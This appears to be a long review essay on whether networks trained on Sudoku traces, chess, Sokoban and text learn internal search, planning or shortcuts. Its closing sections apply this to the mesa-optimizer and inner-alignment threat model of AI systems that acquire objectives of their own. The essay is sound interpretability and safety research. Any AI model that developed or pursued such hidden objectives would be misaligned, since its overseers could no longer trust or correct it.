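The network also has to turn this record into a move. To study this for naked singles, Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the network's output step early, to the activations just before the last layer's hidden units act, and ranked the nine digits for each cell that had a naked single. The right digit came first in 98.77 percent of cases. At this point the activations mostly identify the digit that belongs in the cell, but the network hasn't yet selected that cell to fill next.

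The last layer has 3,456 hidden units, which makes 279,936 pairs of a unit and a cell. For each pair, Kniazev and Fijalkow took the unit's average response when the cell had exactly one candidate and subtracted the unit's highest average response for any other number of candidates. Nearly all the differences were close to zero. The 91 units with a difference above 3 are the naked single detectors. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one detector and 10 have two.

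When one of these units fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount and barely affects other cells. Earlier layers have already given the right digit the highest score in that cell, so the unit only has to raise the cell's scores above those of other cells.

To test the units, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 boards that had two naked singles at once. They disabled the unit or units for the cell the network was about to fill by fixing them at their average response. The score of the correct placement fell by 11.4 points and its probability by 0.59. The other naked single on the same board served as the control, and its score rose by 0.66. The network therefore switched from the first cell to the other.

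The paper reports that a unit's direct effect on its cell is 3.00 points, which seems to conflict with a drop of 11.4. The 3.00 is probably the effect at an activation of 1, since Kniazev and Fijalkow computed it from the units' output weights. A unit with an activation of 3.8 would then add 11.4 points.

The size of the boost probably reflects the order in which the solver fills cells. The solver writes every naked single before it looks for hidden singles, although a hidden single is just as certain. A network that imitates it therefore has to rank naked singles well above all other correct moves. These detectors do that, so they seem to have learned the solver's order as well as the rule.

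The 81 separate detectors are weak evidence that the network learned a bundle of shortcuts. A programmer would write the naked single rule once and apply it to each cell, but even a network with a perfectly general method would probably need separate units for separate cells. At the position where the network chooses its move, one list of 576 numbers describes the whole board. A hidden unit applies fixed weights to that list, so it can't run the same test on one cell after another. The better evidence for shortcuts is that the units detect when a cell has one candidate left, and nothing in their behavior involves trying a digit and checking what follows.

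A simple total determines whether one digit is a candidate, but detecting that exactly one of nine digits is a candidate takes a further step. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't trace this computation between the record and the detectors, and they don't explain how the network detects hidden singles either. In the early experiments, on one board where only hidden singles remained, the network spread its probability over several of them and left others out of its top predictions. It also gave some probability to a correct placement that neither single rule justified. A network that applied the solver's rule evenly would have included every hidden single, so this network may apply the rule less consistently than it does the one for naked singles, although one board isn't enough to establish that.

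Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they studied only one architecture and one kind of puzzle. They haven't tested whether the same record and detectors develop in networks of other sizes or in networks trained on traces without backtracking. They also don't explain how the attention heads select the positions they read from, and their evidence that the network uses the probe directions comes from one editing method.

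### Guesses and dead ends

Guesses are the harder test because, when no single remains, the network must pick a cell with as few candidates as possible and then a digit for it.

The 91 detectors can't find the cells with the fewest candidates, because they are inactive whether a cell has two candidates or five. Some other part of the network must do this, but nobody has identified it. Nor has anyone shown how the network chooses between a cell's candidate digits, or whether it represents what would follow from each. The guesses in its training traces were random, so training didn't reward comparing consequences. The network could still do so, but no experiment has tested this.

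One preliminary observation from the early experiments concerns what happens after a guess fails. On one board, R6C7 could hold 1 or 5. When the network opened its first guess, a probe showed 5 as still available in column 7. The network placed the 5, reached a contradiction several steps later and abandoned the branch. When it opened the next guess, the probe showed 5 as no longer available in column 7, although the board had returned to its earlier state, with no 5 in that column. After the network placed the 1, the probe showed 5 as available again.

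The timing fits a temporary exclusion of the 5 better than a leftover trace of the abandoned guess, which should persist after the next placement. The network may mark the failed digit as if it were already present, so that the mechanism that blocks illegal moves also blocks a repeat of the guess. If so, R6C7 would briefly appear to have only one candidate, and its naked single detector might fire and place the 1. Checking whether that detector fires at the second guess would test this explanation.

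The drift in the probes' thresholds probably can't explain the change, because the board was equally full at both guesses. But the observation comes from printed examples, was not tested by intervention, and does not appear in the paper. Even if it holds up, it shows only that the network stores which option it has tried, as written search requires. The network identified that option as bad by writing out the branch.

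The network that Giannoulis and colleagues trained to make one good guess would be a better place to look for comparison. Its 81 extra positions exchange information with each other and with the position that makes the guess. They say this lets the model base its guess on "multiple coordinated cell predictions", but they don't test whether the guess depends on those predictions. The layout makes this easy to test by overwriting the prediction for one cell and checking whether the guess changes.

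### A solver that hardly uses its search

The networks described so far all learned from a solver's steps. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Davis, Haller and colleagues instead trained a network on solutions alone and placed it inside a search program. The program keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell. On each pass, the network gives every remaining candidate a confidence, and the program deletes those below a threshold. If the network detects a contradiction, the program abandons the attempt. Otherwise, if the puzzle isn't finished, it picks a random cell, fixes one digit there and runs the network again. The candidate lists record the search much as the tokens in a solver trace do.

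Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, rebuilt the system and tested it on puzzles he generated himself. A single pass left almost nothing for the search to decide. On six-by-six grids with 20 clues, it reduced every blank cell to one digit in all 180 test puzzles. On nine-by-nine grids with 25 clues, his best version did the same for 94 to 96 percent of blank cells.

He then gave the network a harder set of six-by-six grids, with 14 clues, and tried six search methods. These combined two ways of handling a contradiction (starting over or backtracking) with three ways of choosing the next cell (at random, by fewest candidates or with a learned rule). All six methods solved the same 137 of 180 puzzles, but backtracking, together with a list of rejected grids, cut the number of wrong grids the system produced from 74,864 to 50.

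In all 43 failures, the first pass deleted a digit that the solution needs, which didn't happen in any of the puzzles the program solved. The program never restores a deleted candidate within an attempt, and every new attempt starts with the same pass, so no search method could recover. Stricter thresholds didn't help because the network had ruled out the correct digits with high confidence.

Komissarov ran the network on eight versions of each board with the digits randomly relabeled, translated the answers back, and kept any candidate that survived in at least one version. With this procedure, the network solved all 180 puzzles without further training. Running it eight times on the unchanged boards fixed none of the 43 errors. A solver that follows the rules of Sudoku gives the same answer whatever the digits are called, so this network had learned patterns specific to particular digits.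 Relabeling during training had an even larger effect on the nine-by-nine grids, raising accuracy from below 1 percent to 96.5 percent.

Komissarov's result is stronger evidence against a general procedure than anything in the study by Kniazev and Fijalkow, whose naked single detectors treat the nine digits almost alike. The difference may come from the amount of data, since Komissarov's six-by-six network trained on 1,020 puzzles and theirs trained on 2.7 million.

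The training target largely explains why the search goes unused. At each step, the network learns to keep exactly the candidates that appear in a solution consistent with the current board. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so the target is the finished grid from the first pass, and a network that met it perfectly would solve the puzzle in that pass.

Komissarov concludes that such systems are "one-shot amortized predictors rather than learned search procedures", meaning that training has already done the work that a search would do each time. His experiments support this for the search outside the network, but they don't show what happens within a pass. On the nine-by-nine grids, a single pass runs four layers 16 times, for a total of 64 layers of computation, eight times as many as in the trace-trained networks. When Davis and colleagues cut the 16 rounds to one, accuracy on their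 hard puzzles dropped from 99.9 to 48 percent. The rounds could be following chains of deductions, or even testing options, but Komissarov trained no probes on them.

His puzzles are also easy for ordinary programs. A standard backtracking solver needs a median of zero guesses on the six-by-six grids and three on the nine-by-nine. AI agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction, and he says he did not review all of the code line by line. He has published the code and raw results, and the pattern of failures recurred when he repeated the training from different random starts.

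The search became useful on a different problem, which was to color the 40 points of a random network with three colors so that no two linked points match, starting with no colors given. Any valid coloring stays valid if two colors are swapped, so at the start every color is possible at every point and none can be deleted. The first pass settled only 1.4 percent of the points. Backtracking raised the share of puzzles solved by an average of 2.9 percentage points over restarting, across three training runs. Even so, the system solved at most about a third of the easiest puzzles in most runs, and none once the points averaged 3.5 or more links. An ordinary backtracking solver handles those in about a thousandth of a second.

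## Look-ahead and shortcuts in networks trained on other tasks

Nobody has tested whether a trace-trained Sudoku network compares the outcomes of different guesses. Similar tests on networks that play chess and Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, found that both represent later moves before choosing the current one. Other networks find paths in graphs or do arithmetic by methods that skip most of the steps a person would take. These networks differ in what their training rewarded, whether they could write down intermediate steps, and how much they compute before each decision.

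### A chess network that learns from a hidden search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that combines a neural network with a *tree search*, a procedure that plays out many continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. During training, Leela searches from each position and records what share of its visits went to each legal move. The network learns to predict those shares from the board alone. Its training targets don't include the continuations the search explored.

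This target rewards looking ahead, unlike a trace full of random guesses. If two moves look equally good but the search gives one of them 93 percent of its visits and the other 7 percent, a network that splits its probability evenly has an average loss of 0.69 nats, while one that matches the visits has a loss of 0.25. The visit counts reflect the consequences of each move, so a network that works out those consequences can predict the counts better.

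Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the Leela network without its search program, so it picked each move in a single forward pass through 15 layers. From 900,000 online puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and a smaller version of it doesn't. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether the activations for h4, where the third move ends, affect the choice of the first move.

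The researchers used *activation patching*. They altered a small detail of the position, such as where one piece stands, so that Leela preferred a different move. Then they copied the activations of one square from the altered position into a run on the original. At layer 10, copying the destination square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

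Many of Leela's attention heads connect squares in the way that a particular piece moves. Researchers took the heads that match the piece making the third move, such as the rook heads for a rook, and stopped them from reading the square where that piece would land. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces from reading that square had little effect. So the network seems to compute what a piece would do from a square it hasn't reached yet. Another head, in layer 12, carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking that one connection did more damage than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together.

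A probe predicted the third move in 92 percent of the puzzles, against 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Together, these experiments are much stronger evidence of look-ahead than anyone has for a Sudoku network. But Jenner and colleagues chose unusually difficult positions and followed only one line of play in each, so they don't claim that Leela compares lines, which they would call search.

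### Two lines of play at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such a comparison in 609 puzzles where Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. When he patched the square of the third move in one line, the network often shifted toward the first move of the other line. This is close to the test of internal search described in the first section.

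The result suggests planning, but patching a square replaces everything the network has stored there, including facts about the current board. Cruz says he can't tell whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. In a forced sequence, a network could recognize a familiar combination and represent all its moves together, without working out the third move from the first two.

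His other results are mixed evidence that Leela uses a general search procedure. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, and no single head matters much in the most common other three-move patterns. The head is also more important in positions that lead to checkmate. A general search procedure shouldn't depend so much on the type of position. But the same head also seems to respond to the capture pattern when it occurs at moves 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, so Leela doesn't have separate machinery for each future move. Probes could also detect the seventh move, though with low accuracy.

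### Learned preferences that override look-ahead

Even if a network looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output step to the activations after each layer, much as Kniazev and Fijalkow did with their Sudoku network. They found puzzles where this gave the correct move at a middle layer but a different move at the final layer, including checkmates that needed only one step of look-ahead.

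The researchers collected 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles, repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on them, and again found evidence of look-ahead. Patching the square of the third move again had a large effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. Most of the right moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. When the researchers changed activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

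Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's own training search on these positions, and it put 93.1 percent of its visits on the right move on average, so the training target isn't the cause. They conclude that the network learned a preference for safe play that usually helps but can outweigh a correct calculation. On their general set of 10,000 puzzles, the best setting of the same push solved 519 more puzzles but lost 129 that the network had solved before, so the preference is sometimes useful even in puzzles.

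Leela therefore combines look-ahead with rules of thumb, so neither account from the first section describes it fully. For the argument about inner optimizers, this means that even if a network searches internally, the search needn't control what the network does.

A network trained on the results of a hidden search can also learn patterns without learning much look-ahead. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained networks for Go and for Gomoku, a game won by getting five stones in a row. In some training runs, a helper program steered the search toward forced moves, such as blocking an opponent who is about to win. The networks never received the helper's output and could learn only from the moves the search favored.

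The researchers then removed the helper and tested the networks with a short search. In Gomoku, the program found 26.3 percent of the forced defenses when it had trained with the helper and 13.8 percent when it hadn't. In Go, the figures were 33.8 and 0.6 percent. With the helper back on, the score was close to 100 percent in both games, so training had transferred only part of the skill. In a separate comparison, the gain was 17.3 percentage points on kinds of threat that had appeared in training and 1.3 on new ones. The networks seem to have learned particular shapes. But the helper found threats by fixed rules, so shapes may have been the natural thing to learn from it. The researchers also didn't examine the networks for internal look-ahead.

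### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent in the studies below learned by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a network's weights so that actions followed by reward become more likely. In one version, the agent gets a reward of −0.1 for each step, 1 for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing a level. The training uses no example solutions and no search program.

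The network is small, with three layers and 1.29 million weights. It runs those layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. It also carries its activations over to the next move, giving it a memory that a forward pass of a Sudoku network lacks.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from the agent's activations which direction it will next push a box off each square. Together, these predictions form paths from boxes to targets. The paths became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers. In the examples they show, the agent seems to extend paths forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, and to replace a route that turns out to be blocked.

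The researchers then edited the plan in 200 levels where a box could reach its target by a short or a long route and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's "no push" direction to the activations on the short route. At the box's starting square, they added the direction for a push along the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for edits along random directions of the same size. The editing experiment on the Sudoku record did not include this control.

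Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict where boxes would go up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before it acts and that its plan changes 60 percent faster during these circles. The reward can favor circling because a few extra steps lower it much less than making the level unsolvable does. Circling gives the agent more time to compute, much as writing tokens does for a trace-trained model.

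But they distinguish having a plan from searching. They define *search* as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out, and selecting the one with the highest value. They saw the agent revise plans, but didn't find two complete plans represented at the same time or any estimate of a plan's value, so they conclude with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense. Bush and colleagues looked at much the same behavior and saw a strong resemblance to a known search algorithm.

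Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly explain the disagreement in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the network's weights. They found that certain activations represent a push in one direction from one square. A set of weights extends an active path one square at a time, in a straight line if possible and otherwise around a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing its last steps so that another route can grow. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

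To test what these activations do, the researchers erased what the network had carried over from its previous step. Erasing the 59 groups of activations that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, and erasing the other 37 groups lowered it by 10.5 percent. Part of this gap comes from the different numbers of groups, but erasing a random 37 of the path groups still lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

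The mechanism does most of what a search does, as it generates routes, rejects those that hit an obstacle, and settles conflicts between the rest. But it chooses between routes by the strength of their activations, and nobody has identified a part of the network that scores the routes against an objective. The agent is therefore an uncertain case under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, which requires an explicitly represented objective.

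This procedure is nevertheless more general than any that anyone has found in a Sudoku network. The agent trained on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which stabilizes longer paths. The architecture partly explains this result, because such a network applies the same weights to every square. It can also reuse its layers, which removes the obstacle that *Searching for Search* describes for transformers. Planning may not require recurrence, though, since both Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues report evidence of plans in a Sokoban agent built as a ResNet, which passes each input through its layers only once.

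### Doing many steps in a few layers

A network that has to produce the result of a long computation may find a quicker way to do it. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2022) proves that transformers can take such shortcuts when simulating automata, which are machines that read symbols one by one and change their state after each according to fixed rules. Its experiments show that ordinary training also finds these shortcuts.

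A light switch is a simple automaton. Given a thousand symbols, each meaning "press" or "wait", a program could update the state after each one to find out whether the light ends up on. A network can instead count the presses in parallel and check whether the total is even. This shortcut gives the right answer for every sequence, so a network can avoid step-by-step computation without relying on shallow patterns that work only in common cases.

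Networks can use a similar shortcut in graph search. A graph is a set of points joined by links, and a typical task is to find out whether one point can be reached from another. The usual program follows links one at a time and goes back at dead ends. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), researchers trained transformers on such problems and worked out what the networks had learned. For each point, the activations store a set of points reachable from it, and the network merges these sets from layer to layer. If a set covers everything within two links, merging it with the sets of the points at its edge covers everything within four. Under ideal conditions, eight layers of doubling would cover paths of 256 links.

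With this method, the network processes all routes at once and keeps only the information about where they lead. It solves a search problem without internal search, because it never tries and rejects routes, or scores and compares them.

The networks learned this only with a suitable mix of training examples. As the graphs grew, the networks had more difficulty learning the task, and making the networks bigger didn't help. They still struggled on larger graphs when they were allowed to write out intermediate steps. This is a reason not to explain the Sudoku results by written search alone. Writing out steps makes a long computation possible, but a network still has to learn to read a large problem and perform each step reliably.

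Proofs don't predict this difficulty. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) develops a theory of how training can lead a transformer to write out this search as a trace.

### Arithmetic and Othello

Large language models give the clearest example of a collection of shortcuts. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examines how language models answer short arithmetic problems and finds no general procedure such as adding column by column and carrying. It describes the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics", in which individual hidden units respond to simple properties of the problem or its result. For example, one unit raises the scores of answers such as 5 and 005, and the paper classifies it by both a digit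 pattern and a range from 4 to 6.

A network can add correctly without any single unit identifying the answer. Suppose one unit raises the scores of results between 150 and 160, another raises those of results ending in 8, and a third raises those of even numbers. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three. With enough overlapping rules, the correct answer usually gets the highest total score, even though no part of the network has computed the sum in the ordinary way.

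The text these models learned from mostly gives the answer without the working, so training rewards hidden computation, as it does with the traces of Shah and colleagues. In arithmetic, that computation turned out to be a set of rules, which shows that leaving out the working doesn't by itself lead to a general procedure. This is consistent with the chess results, since short sums have no alternatives to compare.

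Othello networks are often cited as evidence for the other side. A move in this board game can flip several of the opponent's discs, yet researchers could read the state of the board from a network trained only on lists of moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) discuss this case in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and propose criteria for saying that a network has learned one. They deliberately leave out the ability to simulate the results of actions, so a network can have a *world model* in their sense without looking ahead.

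One of their conditions is that a simple function of the raw input must not already give the same information. The record that Kniazev and Fijalkow found in their Sudoku network fails this condition when the input is a list of clues. Each placement is one token, so a row contains a 5 exactly when one of nine particular tokens is in the list, and a weighted sum over the tokens can detect that. In Othello, a disc's color depends on combinations of earlier moves, which a weighted sum can't capture in general. The Sudoku network still had to gather the facts in one place and use them. But its record is less impressive than a record of an Othello board, at least until the first dead end, when the network has to leave out the abandoned placements.

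### Fitting a model to the context

Some networks run an optimization inside their forward pass without planning. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers. Each sequence came from its own hidden rule, which the network had to work out from the earlier items.

In the simplest case, each item is a fixed matrix Φ times the one before, plus noise. The natural way to estimate Φ is to choose the one that makes the smallest errors on the sequence so far, that is, to minimize

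L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s(i+1) − Φ s(i)‖²,

where s(i) is the i-th item and the sum runs over the pairs already seen. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, with Φ a single number, the sum is smallest at Φ = (1·2 + 2·4 + 4·8) / (1 + 4 + 16) = 42/21 = 2, and the prediction for the next item is 16.

The researchers proved that one layer of a simplified attention mechanism can perform a step of gradient descent on L, and that a stack of such layers can get close to the best Φ. In the example, one step from Φ = 0 with step size 1/21 reaches Φ = 2. They then looked for this mechanism in trained networks and found that the first layer had learned to put the previous item into the activations for the current one, as the theory requires. They conclude that, on the tasks they studied, the networks had learned to fit a model to their context by gradient-based optimization.

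They call this mechanism a mesa-optimizer, and the name is defensible under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Training produced a process that improves Φ according to a criterion similar to, but not the same as, the one the programmers minimized. The result is good evidence that next-token training can install an optimization procedure inside a network.

But this is optimization in a narrower sense than search over plans. The network adjusts the coefficients of a formula to fit past data, whereas a planner has to compare actions by predicting what each would lead to. The fitting problem also has a smooth bowl shape, with a single best Φ given enough data, so the network can move straight toward the answer without guessing and backtracking. Choosing a digit for R8C8 is different, because no gradient leads from a wrong digit to the right one.

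The mesa-objective is also close to the base objective. Training penalizes errors on the next item, and the internal process reduces errors on earlier items. The two objectives can diverge if the rule changes halfway through a sequence, but the result is a bad prediction. The mechanism doesn't refer to events outside the sequence, so it offers little support for the worry that a predictor will acquire goals about the world.

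### Which training conditions go with look-ahead

The table compares these networks with the trace-trained Sudoku model of Kniazev and Fijalkow. For the Sokoban agent, depth means layers per move.

| Network | What training scored | Search written out | Depth | Found inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela (chess) | Visit counts from a hidden search | No | 15 layers | Later moves that affect the present one |
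| Sokoban agent | Reward | No | 9 layers, plus memory | Plans that it extends, prunes and follows |
| Graph networks | The answer | No, with a written variant | Varied | Merged sets of reachable points |
| Automaton networks | The machine's state | No | Far fewer layers than steps | Parallel shortcuts |
| Language models on arithmetic | The next token | No | About 30 layers or more | Overlapping rules of thumb |
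| Sequence predictors | The next item | No | Up to 7 attention layers | A model fitted to the context |
| Sudoku model | The solver's steps | Yes | 8 layers | A board record and rule detectors |

Internal look-ahead may develop when the training target depends on a search that the training data doesn't include. Leela fits this hypothesis well. The Sudoku model also fits, as a case where look-ahead would help little, because its training text contains the whole search and the guesses in that text are random.

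The Sokoban agent goes against the hypothesis as worded, since its training involves no search program. But as with Leela, the score for a move depends on what follows from it. A push that traps a box prevents the agent from getting the reward for finishing, just as a move that loses a queen gets few visits from Leela's search. In both cases the network does better if it anticipates consequences that its input doesn't list. A better version of the hypothesis would therefore refer to hidden consequences, whether a search program or the environment determines them.

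Even that version doesn't guarantee look-ahead. The graph and arithmetic networks also had to produce results without seeing the working, and they learned to merge sets or add up rules of thumb. The Sudoku network that had to fill cells in a fixed order also had a target that depended on a lot of hidden work, and it failed on most puzzles. The Gomoku and Go networks that learned from a steered search gained little on unfamiliar shapes. Hidden consequences seem to require some internal computation, which takes the form of look-ahead only if look-ahead fits into the available layers and no method that needs less computation works.

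Chess and Sokoban may favor look-ahead because rules based on the present board often fail. A sacrifice in chess can look bad until several moves later, and two Sokoban levels that differ by one wall can need opposite first pushes. In Sudoku, by contrast, patterns like the naked pair settle a large share of the hard cells. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has varied how well patterns work while keeping everything else the same.

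Size doesn't explain the differences, since the Sokoban agent has the most developed plans of any network in the table but only 1.29 million weights, about 3 percent of the 42 million in the Sudoku network of Shah and colleagues. Depth is harder to rule out because Leela has nearly twice as many layers as the Sudoku models, and the Sokoban agent can continue an unfinished plan on its next move.

None of these comparisons is controlled, because the cases differ in many ways at once. The closest to a controlled one is between the two Sokoban agents, which learned the same game from reward with different architectures and both showed signs of plans. There is no matching chess network that learned from written searches, and no Sudoku network that learned from reward and went through the same tests.

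The tests also depend on the architecture. Leela and the Sokoban agent have separate activations for each square, so researchers knew where to look for a later move. The Sudoku network of Kniazev and Fijalkow has no such layout, so researchers would first have to work out how its activations might encode the result of a guess. Some of the difference between these networks may therefore come from how easy they are to examine.

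## How far the puzzle results carry to large language models

Large language models also learn by next-token prediction, but their training text differs from solver traces. Some of the differences make it more likely that a large model plans inside its forward pass, and others make it less likely.

### How ordinary text differs from a solver trace

The rules of Sudoku fit in a sentence and never change, so a few hundred patterns cover most of what a solver needs. No comparable set of patterns covers contracts, love letters and computer code. This favors premise 3, the claim that a compact search takes fewer of a network's resources than a large set of rules. But a search also has to work out what each option leads to, and outside Sudoku this usually involves guesswork. Someone planning a negotiation has to guess each reply, and if each guess is right with probability 0.8, five in a row are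 all right only about a third of the time. Open-ended domains therefore make both stored rules and deep search less effective, and it isn't obvious which is affected more.

Search also needs a way to recognize failure, and puzzles make this unusually easy. Giannoulis and colleagues point out that a model that can reliably detect a valid solution could, given unlimited time, solve any such problem by writing random tokens until a solution turned up. Prose has no equivalent of a Sudoku cell with no candidates left, so a bad plan for an essay may become apparent only several paragraphs later, or never.

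Recent results suggest that being able to check moves easily helps language models solve puzzles. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 20 kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku. Models either wrote the whole solution in a single answer or made moves through a program that reports any rule the board breaks. Without extended reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of 30 puzzles in a single answer and nine of the same 30 with the program. It also had many more turns with the program, so checking doesn't explain the whole gain. Puzzles also suit search better than most text does, and a network that learns to search on puzzles might not learn to do so elsewhere.

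Human writers rarely record the options they rejected, but their plans for later words affect earlier ones. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant," the writer chose "an" because of the word after it. Suppose that "a" follows such openings 80 percent of the time and "an" the other 20 percent. A network that predicts from these frequencies alone has a loss of −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats, at "an". A network that has already inferred "accountant" has almost no loss there. Training on ordinary text therefore rewards look-ahead wherever an early word depends on a later one. In a Sudoku trace with random guesses, look-ahead doesn't improve the prediction of a guess, because the solver chose it without looking ahead.

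The reward for planning is small, though. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suggest a reason, following Bachmann and Nagarajan. During training, the next input is always the real text, whatever the network predicted. A network that fails to plan for "accountant" is penalized only once, at "an", and then receives the correct "an" as input anyway. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in models that learn from their own output by reinforcement learning, because those models have to continue from their own mistakes. Next-token training on solver traces also supplies the real text as input, which is a reason to expect little planning in both cases.

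The last difference is the number of tasks and authors. A Sudoku network imitates one program with one aim, while a language model has to predict thousands of kinds of text by authors who want different things. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, a variety of tasks is what makes a reusable search worthwhile. But the same network has to continue both a smuggler's plan and a customs officer's, so any planning machinery that serves both must take its aim from the context. This variety strengthens premise 3 but weakens premise 5, the claim that the search carries an objective of its own, because no single objective would predict both authors well. Developers later train their models toward narrower aims, such as following instructions, but that training can't support the claim that prediction alone produces an inner optimizer.

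### Why a search is not yet a goal

A program that searches has a test for success, which is much less than having a goal of its own. The rules define that test in Sudoku, and the formula in the prompt defines it for a SAT network. If the user supplies another formula, the network works on that one, and no preference carries over from the previous formula.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the *outer alignment problem*, the gap between what programmers intend and what training rewards, from the *inner alignment problem*, the gap between what training rewards and the objective that a mesa-optimizer ends up with. The puzzle studies have a clear outer gap, because the researchers want finished grids but imitation rewards a network for copying wrong guesses along with right ones. Giannoulis and colleagues narrowed this gap by switching to a penalty that counts only backdoor guesses. None of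 the studies tests for an inner gap.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner gap with biological evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Yet some people choose not to have children, which shows that human aims differ from the criterion that produced them. Testing for this gap in a neural network requires a situation where pursuing the training criterion and pursuing another plausible objective would lead to different actions. Sudoku offers very few such situations, and those would only distinguish between two objectives about digits.

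The worry behind premise 5 also requires the objective to persist across prompts. A network could search internally without error on every Sudoku board without having such an objective.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers have looked directly for internal planning in large models, and the best-known evidence comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model. It is built from *features*, units that often respond to one recognizable concept, such as a word or a sound.

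Researchers gave a large language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words before the rhyme changed to suit "habit". They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70 percent of the time. In the one poem where they varied the position of the edit, it worked only at the line break.

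This is look-ahead as the first section defined it, because the representation of a later word affects the choice of earlier ones. It also resembles choosing between options, since two candidates are active at once. But the experiments don't show that the model works out how a line ending in "habit" would read before it chooses "rabbit". The candidates may just compete by strength of activation, as routes do in the Sokoban agent.

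*Searching for Search* predicts that a general planner should take its target as a separate input. The injection experiment matches this prediction, since replacing the target redirected the rest of the line. However, the target is a single word that the model derives from the previous line and needs for about eight more words. The experiment gives no evidence of a goal that lasts beyond the poem.

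Lindsey and colleagues report that they found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model improvised the others or their tools missed the plan. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Their result shows that a large model sometimes plans a rhyme, but it gives little evidence of how often large models plan in general.

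### Follow-up studies in open models

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning than most earlier work. A representation of a later word counts as planning only if it causes the model to write that word and also leads it to write a context in which the word fits. They tested five open-weight Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

On sentences like the one about the accountant, the two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. The researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely in models that had written it, and amplifying them made it more likely in models that had not. This is planning two words ahead, and it develops gradually as models grow.

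Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. The largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, but it typically began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching end became active, and the model attended back to the first line to retrieve the sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40 percent of cases, but the words they wrote before it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. In a small minority of couplets, the largest model seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night", a few words ahead.

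They conclude that models acquire "piecemeal planning abilities" instead of one mechanism that serves every task. A model may plan for "an" but not for a rhyme because predicting "an" reduces its loss more and the model is too small to learn both. These models therefore seem to learn look-ahead one task at a time, much as the naked single detectors cover one cell at a time.

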